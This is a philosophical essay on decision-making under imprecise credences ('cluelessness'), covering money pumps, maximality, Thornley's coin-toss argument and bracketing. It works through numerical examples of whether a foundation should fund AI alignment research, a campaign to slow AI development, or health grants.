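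Foundations might also become inconsistent by asking their advisers for a new range each year instead of updating the old one. Yanç (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, gives an example, restated here as a choice between a risky grant and a safe one. The risky grant does 1 unit of good if some proposition is true and 1 unit of harm if it is false, and the safe grant is worth 0.3 units. The foundation's credence in the proposition runs from 30% to 70%. It then gets a favourable signal, which is 80% likely if the proposition is true and 20% likely if it is false. Updating every credence in that range gives a new range from about 63% to 90%. The risky grant's lowest expected value is then 0.26, so a maximin foundation, which chooses the option with the highest such minimum, makes the safe grant. But the advisers, starting again from a best estimate of 80%, might draw the new range from 70%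 to 90%. The lowest expected value is then 0.4, and the foundation makes the risky grant that it had planned to refuse after this signal.

Yanç also notes that a fixed but unknown fact doesn't generally give a rectangular set, because the same fact affects what happens in every branch of the decision tree. Whether an alignment programme does net harm seems to be a fact of this kind. A foundation that made its representor rectangular would be treating the programme's effect as if it could depend on which study came out first.

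### Deferring to a better-informed self

Before the report arrives, the foundation prefers to fund the project, but it knows that it will soon be better informed and have no preference. It might wonder whether it should give up its preference now.

Caspar Hare raised a similar question in 2010 with a puzzle called opaque sweetening, which concerns incomparable values instead of imprecise credences. Suppose a foundation knows exactly what a malaria grant and a poverty grant would achieve, but finds the outcomes incomparable, and would still find them incomparable if either were improved by 1 unit. Someone has tossed a fair coin and hidden the result. The foundation must choose between two options.

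| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain option | Malaria grant | Poverty grant |
| Sweetened option | Poverty grant plus 1 | Malaria grant plus 1 |

The sweetened option gives the foundation the same chance of making each grant, with an extra unit either way. By a principle called stochastic dominance, the foundation should therefore prefer this option. But it knows that once it sees how the coin landed, it will have no preference between the results of the two options.

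Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the foundation should take the sweetened option if incomplete preferences are rational at all. They deny that we may always adopt the attitudes we would have if we knew everything. Suppose one option pays a bonus if the coin landed heads, and another pays the same bonus if it landed tails. You know you won't be indifferent once you see the coin, but you should be indifferent now. So anyone who thinks the foundation may copy its future lack of preference has to explain why that attitude is special.

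They also reject the argument that, since only final results matter, an option can't be better if it never leads to a result one prefers. In their example, someone can't rank being a lawyer, which pays better, against being a poet, which is more fulfilling. One coin toss makes the person a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. A second toss swaps the two careers and adds a dollar to each salary. The chances of a fulfilling career are the same, but the expected pay is a dollar higher with the second toss. The person therefore has a reason to choose the second toss, based entirely on things they care about in the final results. Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for the same verdict, using transitivity and the sure-thing principle.

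Someone with imprecise credences who follows maximality reaches this verdict without further argument. If the two grants in the table are the alignment grant and the health grant from the earlier money pumps, the sweetened option is worth exactly 1 more on every function, because the coin is fair and unrelated to the alignment programme. The foundation must therefore take the sweetened option, even though it will find the two results incomparable once it sees how the coin landed.

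The case against copying a future lack of preference also applies to the project, so the foundation may go on preferring to fund it while it waits for the report. But Hare's agent would lack a preference even with full information, because the goods themselves are incomparable. With the same information, the foundation would know whether the project succeeds and would have a clear preference. So the point about what people care about in the final results doesn't support funding here. The case for funding rests on every function agreeing before the report, and that doesn't settle what the foundation should do afterward, when they disagree.

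A 2026 contest entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, reads DiGiovanni's normative premise as a claim about the verdict of a better-informed evaluator. Francis and Gustafsson's objection doesn't threaten this premise, since they accept that we may adopt a preference we know we would have with full information. DiGiovanni's idealised evaluator also has exact expected values, so its preferences have no gaps for us to adopt. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) proves that people with coherent imprecise credences defer to their better-informed selves in one precisely defined sense, and treats this as a way in which they value evidence. Even so, such people sometimes pay to avoid evidence.

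In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a puzzle related to Hare's to argue against incomparable values altogether. Suppose neither an artist's life nor a banker's life is better. In one lottery, a coin flip determines which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In another, both become artists on heads and bankers on tails, and the artists' lives are slightly better than the artist's life in the first lottery. Each person has better prospects in the second lottery, so it seems better overall. But none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's.

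They think believers in incomparable values would do best to reject Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reject it too. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to an even chance of a job with $100,000 and 55 days or one with $200,000 and 5 days. The first job offers more pay and more holiday than the gamble does on average, yet someone might not prefer it to either of the jobs the gamble could give them.

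Tarsney and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to a foundation whose cluelessness comes only from its credences. Every possible result of its grants is some number of units of good, so the foundation can rank them all. If one grant has a higher expected value than another on every probability function, at least one of its possible results must be better than one of the other's. So the foundation satisfies Negative Dominance without giving up its concern for everyone's prospects. It would violate the principle only if we wrongly treated its situation after the report as a final outcome.

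### Is more research better than doing nothing?

People who aren't sure whether alignment work helps often conclude that they should do more research first. In an appendix to his 2025 essay, DiGiovanni argues that a clueless person may have no reason to do this, at least as far as impartial consequences are concerned. Suppose the foundation will later make the alignment grant if it does nothing now. If it does research now, it will instead find and make a grant worth exactly 2 on every function. That grant's value is positive but incomparable with that of the alignment grant, which is worth between −5 and 12.5, so doing the research is incomparable with not doing it. This holds even if the research costs nothing, carries no risk and doesn't change the foundation's values.

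DiGiovanni admits that the picture is oversimplified and that some other principle might justify the research. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* considers this one of the most seemingly absurd implications of cluelessness, and doubts that people are so clueless that they can't justify even basic learning.

The argument depends on the foundation switching to the reliable grant after doing the research. The foundation could instead plan to make the alignment grant unless the research finds an option that is better according to every function. In DiGiovanni's example, it would then make the alignment grant whatever the research found, so free research would make no difference. But suppose every function gives at least a 10% chance that the research will find a way to run the same programme with 5 more units of benefit. Under this plan, the research is worth at least 0.5 units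 according to every function, so the foundation should do it if it costs less than that, even without knowing whether the programme does more good than harm.

This works only if the foundation keeps to its plan and the research has no large side effects. DiGiovanni points out that our actions can do harm by changing what other people do, even if we are clueless about what they would otherwise have done. Suppose the published research persuades another funder to make the health grant instead of a second alignment grant. On the function where the alignment grant is worth 12.5, that change loses 10.5 units, far more than the 0.5 that the research was worth.

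*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), an essay that Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote for the cluelessness contest, makes the most detailed case for learning by doing. It simulates agents that choose among ten interventions of unknown value and a safe option worth 0. They make 500 choices and get noisy feedback whenever they try an intervention. An agent with exact credences earned about 661 units on average over 300 runs. An agent with a range of credences that picked at random among its permissible options earned about 670, which isn't a meaningful difference. A third agent had the same range but would try an intervention only if the intervention's lowest expected value was above 0. It never tried one, so it learned and earned nothing.

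The result is a stronger objection to worst-case reasoning than to cluelessness. The second agent follows maximality and does as well as the agent with precise credences, whereas the third judges each choice by its worst case and gives no weight to what it might learn. The essay also concedes that a precise best guess does no better than a coin toss in a single choice with evenly balanced evidence and no feedback.

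Its main argument against DiGiovanni concerns whole policies. An agent can stay in a familiar field, where it earns 1 unit per step, or enter an unfamiliar one. If the new field is favourable, the agent earns 2 units per step. If it is harmful, the agent loses 50 units on the first step and then goes back. Compared with staying for T steps, entering gains T units in the first case and loses 51 in the second, so entering is better if the probability that the field is favourable is above 51/(T + 51). That threshold is 34% for 100 steps and 9% for 500. An agent whose credence runs from 15% to 90% should therefore enter if it has 500 steps left, because entering is better at every probability in that range.

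DiGiovanni replied in a comment on *The Learning Trap* that he had claimed only that clueless people have no impartial reason to prefer either course, not that they should default to inaction. He also distinguished discovering some new considerations from discovering all those that could change an action's sign. In the model, a single visit reveals everything that matters about the new field, but a year of alignment research could reveal much about how current systems behave without showing whether the research had made a catastrophe more or less likely.

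His third objection is that nobody knows how long the agent has to benefit from what it learns. At a credence of 15%, entering the new field is worthwhile only if the agent expects at least 289 steps. If some functions in its representor assign that credence and a shorter expected horizon, entering and staying put are incomparable again.

In the same exchange, dan.pandori asked what DiGiovanni could see tomorrow that would convince him that people can know the long-term consequences of their actions. The question is fair because the foundation gains from doing research first only if at least one possible finding would make some option better on every function.

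## Do decisions about alignment work have the structure the objections need?

The foundation in the two-grant case can be certain of missing 5 units only because the example stipulates facts that a real funder would have to find out. Both grants depend on one proposition, whether the alignment programme does net harm, and their pay-offs are exactly opposed. The board knows in the morning what it will decide in the afternoon, and it learns nothing in between. It also measures every result in one unit of value.

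We can compare this with two more realistic pairs of choices. In one, a foundation decides this year whether to fund alignment research, and next year whether to fund a campaign to slow AI development. In the other, a doctor decides whether to join the safety team at an AI company, and some years later whether to leave and campaign for a pause.

### Do both choices depend on the same question?

The campaign looks like a hedge for the research. If alignment research does harm by speeding up dangerous development, slowing development should be especially valuable. The hedge can work even if the pay-offs aren't exact opposites. Suppose the campaign does 14 units of good if the research does net harm and 6 units of harm if it doesn't. With Grant A's pay-offs for the research, funding both yields 4 units in the first case and 9 in the second. Refusing both is still a dominated sequence, even though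 the campaign's expected value on its own ranges from −4 to 10.

But the research might also do harm in ways the campaign would make worse. In his 2025 essay, DiGiovanni uses a framework from Anni Leskelä to separate two questions about a project: whether it would bring about the intended outcome without worse side effects, and whether that outcome would be an improvement. Two of his cases concern the first question. If a safety programme lowers the chance that misaligned AI prevails by half a percentage point, its net effect is +0.0005. If it instead raises that chance by half a point and makes other outcomes less likely, its net effect is −0.0045. Slower development might make up for this kind of failure.

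Funding both can't make up for a mistake about which outcome is better. If a future shaped by humans would be worse than one shaped by misaligned AI, the research and the campaign both aim to prevent the better outcome. Suppose each does 10 units of harm in that case, and otherwise the two together are certain to do 5 units of good. If q is the credence that preventing an AI takeover is a mistake, funding both is worth 5(1 − q) − 20q, or 5 − 25q. A single credence function that puts q above 20% is enough to make funding both incomparable with funding neither.

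The research and the campaign may also do different kinds of good. A delay could deprive patients of new medicines that would have helped them, while the research mainly affects who controls the long-term future. A board that can't weigh these against each other may not be able to rank funding both above funding neither, even if it knows all the facts. Michael St. Jules's *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (2020) offers a partial solution. It gives an example of three projects, scored separately for their effects on people, farmed animals and wild animals. None of the projects is sure to be better than doing nothing, but a budget divided among them in the right proportions has a positive expected effect on each group. Someone who finds such a portfolio can prefer it to doing nothing without deciding how to weigh the groups against each other.

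### Does the funder know what comes next?

A foundation usually knows which proposals it will consider in the current round, but not which ones will arrive next year, so unlike Elga's bettor, it may miss a sure gain through bad luck alone. The doctor's first decision also affects the later offers, since someone who never joins the company may never get the chance to lead a campaign that wants a former insider. The doctor also can't do both jobs at once, so there may be no equivalent of taking both bets.

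New evidence also arrives in the year between decisions, and then even a funder with exact credences can pass up a sure gain. Suppose a foundation is 70% confident that the alignment programme does net harm. Grant A then has an expected value of −2.5, so the foundation refuses it. New studies lower its credence to 30%, which gives Grant B an expected value of −2.5, so it refuses that too. It gets nothing, although the two grants together would have yielded 5 for certain. Yet it maximised expected value each time, and Elga's argument doesn't show that it was irrational, because he assumes that the bettor gets no new evidence. So if a real funder turns down two grants that would have hedged each other, we can't infer much about whether its credences were exact.

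The assumption that no one learns anything between the decisions is most realistic when they are close together, but then a board can usually avoid the problem by voting on both at once. The two-grant case therefore best fits programme officers with separate budgets who decide on the same day without consulting each other.

### Can anyone verify that two grants hedge each other?

Elga's bettor cares only about money, so she can list everything that matters about the bets, but a foundation that cares about all the consequences of its grants can't do the same. Suppose each grant in the two-grant case also has effects that nobody has thought of, and that their expected value runs from −3 to 3. If the unknown effects of the two grants are unrelated, the expected value of funding both runs from −1 to 11, so funding both is no longer better than funding neither under every function. The gain is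 still sure only if the unknown effects never add up to a loss of 5 or more, for example because they cancel.

The board has little reason to expect the two grants' unforeseen effects to cancel out. Both grants would bring money and attention to the same field, so an unforeseen effect of that attention would push both results in the same direction.

A comment on St. Jules's essay turns this worry into a short proof. Suppose that we can add up all the effects of each project in one unit, and that the worst cases for different projects could all occur together. The worst case for a portfolio is then the sum of the worst cases for its projects. That sum can be positive only if at least one of those worst cases is positive, so a portfolio is sure to beat doing nothing only if some project in it is sure to do so alone. If we are clueless about every project, combining them therefore can't guarantee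 an improvement.

St. Jules replied that the worst cases needn't occur together. In the two-grant case, the lowest expected value is −5 for Grant A and −7.5 for Grant B. If both could occur together, funding both grants might be worth −12.5. Funding both is instead worth 5, because the probability function that is worst for either grant is best for the other. So the board needs to know how the grants' failures are related, as well as how each might fail. That relationship is hard to know for someone who is clueless because of outcomes nobody has thought of.

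If unawareness is as severe as DiGiovanni believes, it protects people from the objections. The conclusion of his 2026 summary covers every pair of actions, including funding both grants and funding neither. If no series of real choices is better than another under every function, there are no dominated sequences to avoid. Even the fee in a money pump isn't clearly a loss from an impartial point of view, because nobody can say whether the foundation or the intermediary would do more good with the money. This is little comfort, since the foundation avoids missing sure gains only because it can't identify any. A weaker view, on which people are clueless about alignment work but know that wasting money is bad, lacks this protection.

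### Do the cases need to be realistic?

Elga and Gustafsson could answer that none of this matters, because their arguments are about what rationality requires and so one possible case is enough. A method of addition that goes wrong only for numbers nobody uses is still faulty. On this view, we can imagine a foundation that knows every effect of both grants except whether the programme does net harm, and ask how its range of credences would lead it to act.

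Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) uses contrived cases for a different purpose, to argue against what he calls unconditional cluelessness, the most radical reading of DiGiovanni's claim. But DiGiovanni doesn't seem to hold that view. He wrote in reply to a reader of his summary that people are probably clueless about every pair of actions at present, but could plausibly compare some actions with much more evidence and better models of the cosmos. A case with stipulated pay-offs doesn't refute this claim about our present situation, because it assumes knowledge we lack.

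The dynamic choice objections concern whether a range of credences is a rational response to poor evidence. Contrived cases are a fair test of this, because a rule meant to cover every choice should cover unlikely ones too. If the imagined foundation applies maximality to each grant separately and misses the 5 units, its procedure is at fault, even if such grants are rare. But, as before, that doesn't show that its range of credences is also at fault.

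The likelihood of such cases still matters when deciding how much effort to put into avoiding the loss. Funders can seldom verify that two alignment grants hedge each other, so in practice they probably run little risk of missing a sure gain.

### One grant and a coin toss

In an essay for the EA Forum's Cluelessness Critiques Week (2026), Thornley gives an argument that needs no series of choices, so it doesn't depend on what the foundation will later be offered or learn. He accepts that our credences are imprecise but argues that some actions are still better than others.

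Suppose the foundation can afford only one of the two grants. As before, p is the credence that the alignment programme does net harm.

| Option | Expected value | At p = 10% | At p = 50% | At p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make Grant A | 15 − 25p | 12.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Make Grant B | 25p − 10 | −7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin between the grants | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

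Neither grant is better than doing nothing under every function. But the board could toss a coin, making Grant A if it lands heads and Grant B if it lands tails. The toss is worth the average value of the two grants, which is 2.5 whatever p is. That is better than 0 under every function, so maximality rules out doing nothing.

Thornley calls an action nowhere-optimal if there is no function in the representor on which it has the highest expected value of the available actions. Doing nothing is nowhere-optimal here, because one of the grants is always worth at least 2.5. An action is somewhere-uniquely-optimal if it alone has the highest expected value on at least one function. Grant A meets this condition when p is below 50%, and Grant B does when p is above 50%. The coin toss never does, because at best it ties with both grants, when p is exactly 50%. Thornley uses the coin toss to show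 that doing nothing is a mistake, not to recommend that foundations toss coins.

To turn this into an objection to DiGiovanni, he needs to connect the representor with what the normative premise requires us to expect of our idealised self. He uses three principles:

- Dissent: if some function ranks B above A, we can't expect our idealised self to rank A above B.
- Unanimity: if every function ranks A above B, we can expect our idealised self to do so.
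- Justification: if we can expect our idealised self to rank A above B, we are justified in preferring A on impartial grounds.

Unanimity and Justification imply that the board is justified in preferring the coin toss to doing nothing. If it is, the claim that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other is false.

The result holds for every nowhere-optimal action if there are finitely many actions and the representor is closed and contains every average of its functions. We can think of the choice as a game in which the foundation picks an action and an opponent picks a function. For each function, some action beats the nowhere-optimal one. The minimax theorem then implies that a single lottery over actions beats it for every function.

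This also deals with an oddity Mogensen conceded, that maximality permitted a half-size grant with a fixed cost even though it was never the best option. A coin toss between making the full grant and keeping the money is 0.1 better than the half-size grant under every function.

The other half of Thornley's rule follows from Dissent. If an action is uniquely best on some function, every rival, including every lottery, is worse on that function, so nobody is justified in preferring a rival to it. Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose a nowhere-optimal action and permissible to choose a somewhere-uniquely-optimal one. To find a permissible action, he suggests taking the probabilities we would give if forced to be exact and choosing the action with the highest expected value on them. He remarks that this takes clueless people almost back to where they began.

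The rule lets the board use a different probability function for each choice. Suppose the board can afford both grants but considers them separately. Refusing Grant A is uniquely best when p is above 60%, and refusing Grant B is uniquely best when p is below 40%. The rule therefore permits the board to refuse both, so it can still miss the 5 units it would gain by making both grants.

Thornley also attacks the normative premise without using a coin. In his example, we choose between one option that saves 100 lives if some proposition is true, another that saves 100 lives if it is false, and a third that saves one life for certain. Our credence in the proposition ranges from below 1% to above 99%. Saving only one life seems wrong. Thornley argues that if it is wrong purely because of the consequences, we must be justified in preferring at least one of the other options to it, although our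 idealised self might disagree. This is less persuasive than the argument with the coin, because DiGiovanni could agree that it is wrong to choose the one life from these three options but deny that either gamble is better than it in a pairwise comparison.

### What the judges said

Jesse Clifton, who judged the contest with DiGiovanni and Mogensen, explained why the essay hadn't changed his mind about cluelessness. In the comments that Aldred and Tremlett published with the results, he calls being best on one function "a very thin form of support". For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best on one function but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and push for a pause. Clifton is reluctant to let such weak support override other moral views. He and Thornley disagree less here than they seem to, because Thornley agrees that an action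 can be wrong in terms of impartial consequences and still be permissible once other moral considerations count.

Clifton also doubts that we can tell which real actions are nowhere-optimal. Thornley argued that giving $5 to Make-A-Wish is nowhere-optimal because pure reflection could hardly show that it is better than both of its close neighbours, giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. He conceded that this test doesn't work after a reader pointed out that an action can fail to be strictly better than its neighbours without being worse than anything. Suppose the foundation had another option worth exactly 2.5 under every function. It would never be uniquely best, but it would tie with the two grants at 50%, and no lottery over the available options would beat it. We instead have to ask whether reflection could lead us to judge that giving $5 is at least as good as everything else we could do. Thornley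 still thinks the answer is no, but admits that this is much harder to check.

Even if we know that an action is nowhere-optimal, we may not be able to find the lottery that beats it, since that lottery could involve a huge number of actions. Thornley replies with a case in which you remember once finding a third option that was better than B under every function, but can't remember what it was. He thinks it would still be wrong to choose B. That seems right if A is available and nothing you remember counts against A, but it only rules out B.

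Clifton still doubts whether the board should prefer the coin toss at all. If the coin lands heads, the board must choose between Grant A and doing nothing, which are incomparable, and the same is true of Grant B if it lands tails. So the board prefers tossing the coin to doing nothing, even though it knows that, however the coin lands, it won't prefer carrying out the result to doing nothing. The toss is worth 2.5 only if the board will carry out the result anyway, so the argument still needs some of the resolve that defenders of planning recommend, although it involves a single decision.

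Thornley points out an even stranger consequence. Suppose a lottery gives the board a 90% chance of wasting 0.1 units and a 10% chance of the coin toss between the grants. Its expected value is 0.16 under every function, so the board must prefer it to doing nothing. Yet the most likely result is worse than doing nothing, and the other results are grants that the board can't compare with doing nothing.

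Clifton would like to avoid such preferences, but says he has no replacement for maximality that avoids them, and suspects that any replacement would have serious drawbacks. One suggestion in the discussion was to make the representor rectangular by adding functions on which the programme's effect depends on the coin. If p is 80% after heads and 10% after tails, the toss is worth −6.25, so it no longer beats doing nothing under every function. Thornley objects that no amount of reflection would make anyone believe that a fair coin is related to the programme in this way. The added functions might still help describe how the board chooses, though they wouldn't represent its beliefs.

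### How much of a ranking does this restore?

If the board can afford only one grant, Thornley's argument rules out doing nothing but permits funding either the alignment programme (Grant A) or the team that prepares for its failure (Grant B). The argument doesn't settle whether alignment work does more good than harm, since Grant A is still incomparable with doing nothing. It also rules out doing nothing only if Grant B is available. Without Grant B, doing nothing is permissible because it is the best option whenever p is above 60%.

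The argument is also vulnerable to unawareness, because the coin toss is worth exactly half as much as making both grants. If each grant has unrelated unknown effects worth between −3 and 3, the toss is worth between −0.5 and 5.5, so it no longer beats doing nothing under every function.

However, real foundations can do many things with their money, which helps Thornley. Doing nothing is nowhere-optimal unless it is at least as good as every alternative on some function in the foundation's representor. On that function, nothing the foundation could fund can do net good, including alignment research, campaigns to slow AI development, and preparations for the research to backfire. This is a much more demanding condition than the functions disagreeing about whether alignment work does net good, although a sufficiently pessimistic function might meet it. Alignment work is permissible if some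 function makes it the single best use of the money. A clueless foundation may well have such a function in its representor, but the same reasoning permits any rival project that is uniquely best on another function.

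## What would each verdict mean for choosing whether to fund alignment work?

Cluelessness permits a foundation to fund alignment work, but also many other things. To see how each verdict on the dynamic choice objections would change this, suppose the foundation is considering three grants from earlier sections. The alignment grant is worth 15 − 25p units, where p is the credence that the alignment programme does net harm. The health grant is worth exactly 2 units. The campaign to slow AI development does 14 units of good if the programme does net harm and 6 units of harm if it doesn't, so it is worth 20p − 6 units.

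### If rationality requires an exact credence

If the objections succeed, the board has to replace its range with a single value of p.

| Credence in net harm | Alignment grant | Health grant | Campaign to slow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | −2.5 | 2 | 8 |

The alignment grant is easily the best of the three if p is 0.3, but worse than keeping the money if p is 0.7. Either credence protects the board from sure losses, so needing an exact credence is not enough reason to fund alignment work. The board also needs evidence about what the work does that suggests p is low.

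Grilo uses Elga's argument to set aside the worry about unawareness. Grilo is right that a board with an exact credence can rank its options, but the board could rank alignment work last.

Michael Dickens, whose essay is on the judges' shortlist that Aldred and Tremlett published, defends acting on a best guess with arguments that don't rely on sure losses. He points out that unknown possibilities affect everyday choices too. Nobody can prove a limit on the chance that a sandwich will kill them in some way they have never imagined, yet people eat sandwiches. He also thinks people can have good reasons that they can't spell out, as mathematicians do when they sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. He sees no point at which guesses suddenly become worthless as the subject moves from dice to elections to the far future.

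The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. We trust their hunches because later proofs have confirmed many of them, but nobody has been able to check hunches about the far future this way. Dickens could still be right that such guesses are better than nothing, in which case the board should act on its guess. But if that guess is only slightly better than nothing, the board would have little basis for defending it to someone whose guess is 0.7.

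Other defenders of best guesses, including Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman, claim that people who use exact credences make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni suspects this is circular, because to say which method does better on average, we have to decide how much each past decision counts, and he thinks that amounts to assuming an exact probability distribution over decisions. He also warns that people who accept best guesses should look for whatever is best after counting as many strange considerations as they can, not just the obvious effects.

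### Is avoiding a loss the right kind of reason?

DiGiovanni's more basic reply to the money pumps is that they don't show which option has better expected consequences. Suppose the board adopts a credence of 0.3 to avoid sure losses, and another donor asks why it expects the alignment programme to help. The board could answer that a range of credences would have exposed it to losing 5 units. But that isn't evidence about the programme, and a board that had adopted 0.7 could give the same answer.

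The reply works against anyone who treats the threat of exploitation as a reason to think alignment work does good. It works less well against Elga, who claims that having a range of credences is a mistake and doesn't offer the loss as evidence about H. A board that accepts his claim still has to judge the evidence, and once it has an exact credence, its preference does rest on expected consequences. To resist Elga, DiGiovanni has to reject part of the argument for exactness. He rejects decision-tree separability, which he finds far less plausible than his own premise about what justifies an impartial preference.

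Even if Elga is right, the complaint about arbitrariness remains. He doesn't claim that the evidence supports only one credence, so a board with a credence of 0.3 that the alignment programme helps may have to concede that a board at 0.7 is just as rational, even though the first thinks the programme does net harm and the second funds it.

### If keeping to a plan is enough

Suppose instead that the board may keep its range as long as its choices fit together. It can afford two of the three grants.

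| Grants made | Expected value | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and health | 17 − 25p | below 0.4 |
| Alignment and campaign | 9 − 5p | between 0.4 and 0.52 |
| Campaign and health | 20p − 4 | above 0.52 |

With a range from 0.1 to 0.8, the board may choose any pair of grants, but it may not make only one grant or none, because some pair is then better under every function.

The constraint tightens over time. Suppose the same three proposals return next year, with the same pay-offs and no new evidence. If the board funds alignment and health this year, then the campaign and health next year, the grants are worth 13 − 5p in total. Funding alignment and the campaign in both years is worth 18 − 10p, which is better by at least 1 unit under every function. By switching, the board funds health twice when it could have funded alignment and the campaign a second time, and those two protect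 against each other's failure.

So a foundation that wants to avoid dominated sequences can't let its alignment, health and AI policy teams each follow their own judgement. They need a shared plan or records. But this doesn't favour alignment work, because a foundation that funds the campaign and health every year, and never alignment, is also consistent.

### Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

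If the cluelessness claim holds, we can't rank the three grants by their total consequences, but we might be able to rank them by another standard. The most developed proposal, from *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest.

They illustrate it with Mogensen's choice between bednets and wishes for sick children. The bednets give 10 units to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and the wish gives 1 unit to a sick child. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% after a wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% after bednets, because bednets might increase the population. The wish is therefore worth 6 units in expectation and the bednets between −60 and 15, so the two are incomparable. If future generations are left out,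 the bednets are better, with 10 units against 1.

The proposal comes in two versions. Bottom-up bracketing sets aside each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. Top-down bracketing finds the largest groups for which the comparison is clear, and ranks one option above another if the first is at least as good for all of those groups and better for at least one. The two versions can disagree, as in this case, where the probability of some proposition could be anything from 0 to 1.

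| | Three people's welfare if it is true | Three people's welfare if it is false | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Option Y | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

Only the first person clearly does better under one option, so bottom-up bracketing selects X, even though Y is certain to do 9 more units of good. Top-down bracketing selects Y because the comparison is clear for all three people together. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

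*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defends the other version. As DiGiovanni explains in his judge's comments, the argument is that altruistic reasons come from individual people. The first person has a complaint if we choose Y, and neither of the others has a clear complaint whichever we choose. So it is hard to see why a sum that isn't anybody's welfare should override the first person's complaint. Mogensen replied that this depends on how we pick people out. If we invent the name Twiggy for whoever would get 20 units under Y, then choosing X is certain to be worse for Twiggy.

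### What bracketing would mean for alignment work

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes. We usually know more about how a grant affects people now than about how it will affect people in a thousand years, so bracketing tends to exclude far-future effects, and with them much of the usual case for alignment work.

That conclusion isn't automatic. In response to Clifton's (2025) less formal companion essay, also called *Bracketing cluelessness*, a reader objected that many people worried about AI think it could kill the recipients of bednets fairly soon. Those deaths would still count even if effects on the far future were set aside. Another commenter replied that a funder would still have to show that a specific project lowers this risk in expectation and does more for those still being counted than the best animal welfare work, and doubted both.

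I think the reply is right about what a funder has to show, though someone more confident about near-term AI risk could accept bracketing and still fund alignment work. A campaign to slow AI would have to pass the same test, and the patients who might miss out on new medicines would count against it. Bracketing therefore doesn't favour either one over the other until we know which has clearer effects on people alive today.

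Bracketing doesn't always support near-term projects either. Clifton's example is persuading people to eat less meat. This spares farmed animals but may also leave more land for wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness. If we can't weigh the two groups against each other, one bracketed comparison supports the project and another opposes it, so bracketing gives no verdict.

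What we bracket also matters. Clifton thinks bracketing regions of space and time is more likely to give guidance than bracketing people, but regions have no moral importance in themselves. DiGiovanni is pessimistic about the best-motivated versions of bracketing, because bednets seem to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we can't weigh those effects either.

### Bracketing has its own money pump

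Setting effects aside brings back a worse form of the dynamic choice problem. In an example from Kollin and colleagues, the probability of a proposition could again be anything from 0 to 1, and three options affect two people.

| | Two people's welfare if it is true | Two people's welfare if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Option 2 | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| Option 3 | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

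Bracketing ranks Option 1 above Option 2, because the first person does better and the comparison is unclear for the second. It ranks Option 2 above Option 3 for the same reason. But it also ranks Option 3 above Option 1, because Option 3 has a higher total whether or not the proposition is true. These preferences are cyclic, like those of the professor who pays the dean to leave his contract alone. An agent who brackets and reasons backwards would have to pay, which maximality never required of the clueless foundation.

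Kollin and colleagues block the money pump by adapting wise choice, Rabinowicz's version of planning. Before bracketing anything, the agent discards any plan that at some point has worse total consequences than another acceptable plan still available. Suppose the agent starts with Option 1 and can either pay a small fee to keep it or refuse and then receive offers of Option 2 and Option 3. The agent rules out keeping Option 1, with or without the fee, because Option 3 has a higher total. Of the other two options, Option 2 is better for the first person, so the agent takes it and pays nothing.

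They accept that this involves a minor violation of separability, so bracketing doesn't help a funder who gave up cluelessness because of separability. It helps only if some form of planning or looking back is rational, and in that case the clueless funder could already avoid the sure loss. Bracketing's proponents also suspect that it sometimes fails to recommend gathering information that would change which effects get set aside.

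### Comparing options by degree

Vinding would still count all the effects but reject the idea that two options must be either clearly ranked or not comparable at all. In his example, an action's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of it for a whole group. Under maximality, that action is incomparable with doing nothing. Vinding finds this absurd and thinks the action is better to a very high degree.

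He tentatively suggests a simple measure. If one option is better under every function, we fully favour it. Otherwise, we subtract the midpoint of one option's range of expected values from the midpoint of the other's, then divide by the sum of the two ranges' half-widths. The result lies between −1 and 1.

For the board's range from 0.1 to 0.8, the alignment grant's value runs from −5 to 12.5, with a midpoint of 3.75. The grant is better than the health grant to degree 0.2 and better than the campaign to degree 0.05. If the top of the range rises to 0.9, these degrees fall to 0.05 and −0.08, so the campaign moves ahead of the alignment grant. Vinding can fairly say that a small change in the range changed the degrees only slightly, and that degrees this close to zero shouldn't settle much. But the board still has to choose, and its choice here depends on an endpoint that nobody thinks the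 evidence fixes. The measure also ranks these grants as an exact credence of 0.45 would, so Elga's complaint about the midpoint rule applies to it too.

Clifton raised a different problem in the comments, which is that the measure's verdict can reverse when we add the same background consequences to both options. Vinding gave an example with four probability functions.

| | Expected value under each function | Range |
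|---|---|---|
| First project | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 |
| Second project | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Background | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1 to 1 |
| First project plus background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 |
| Second project plus background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 |

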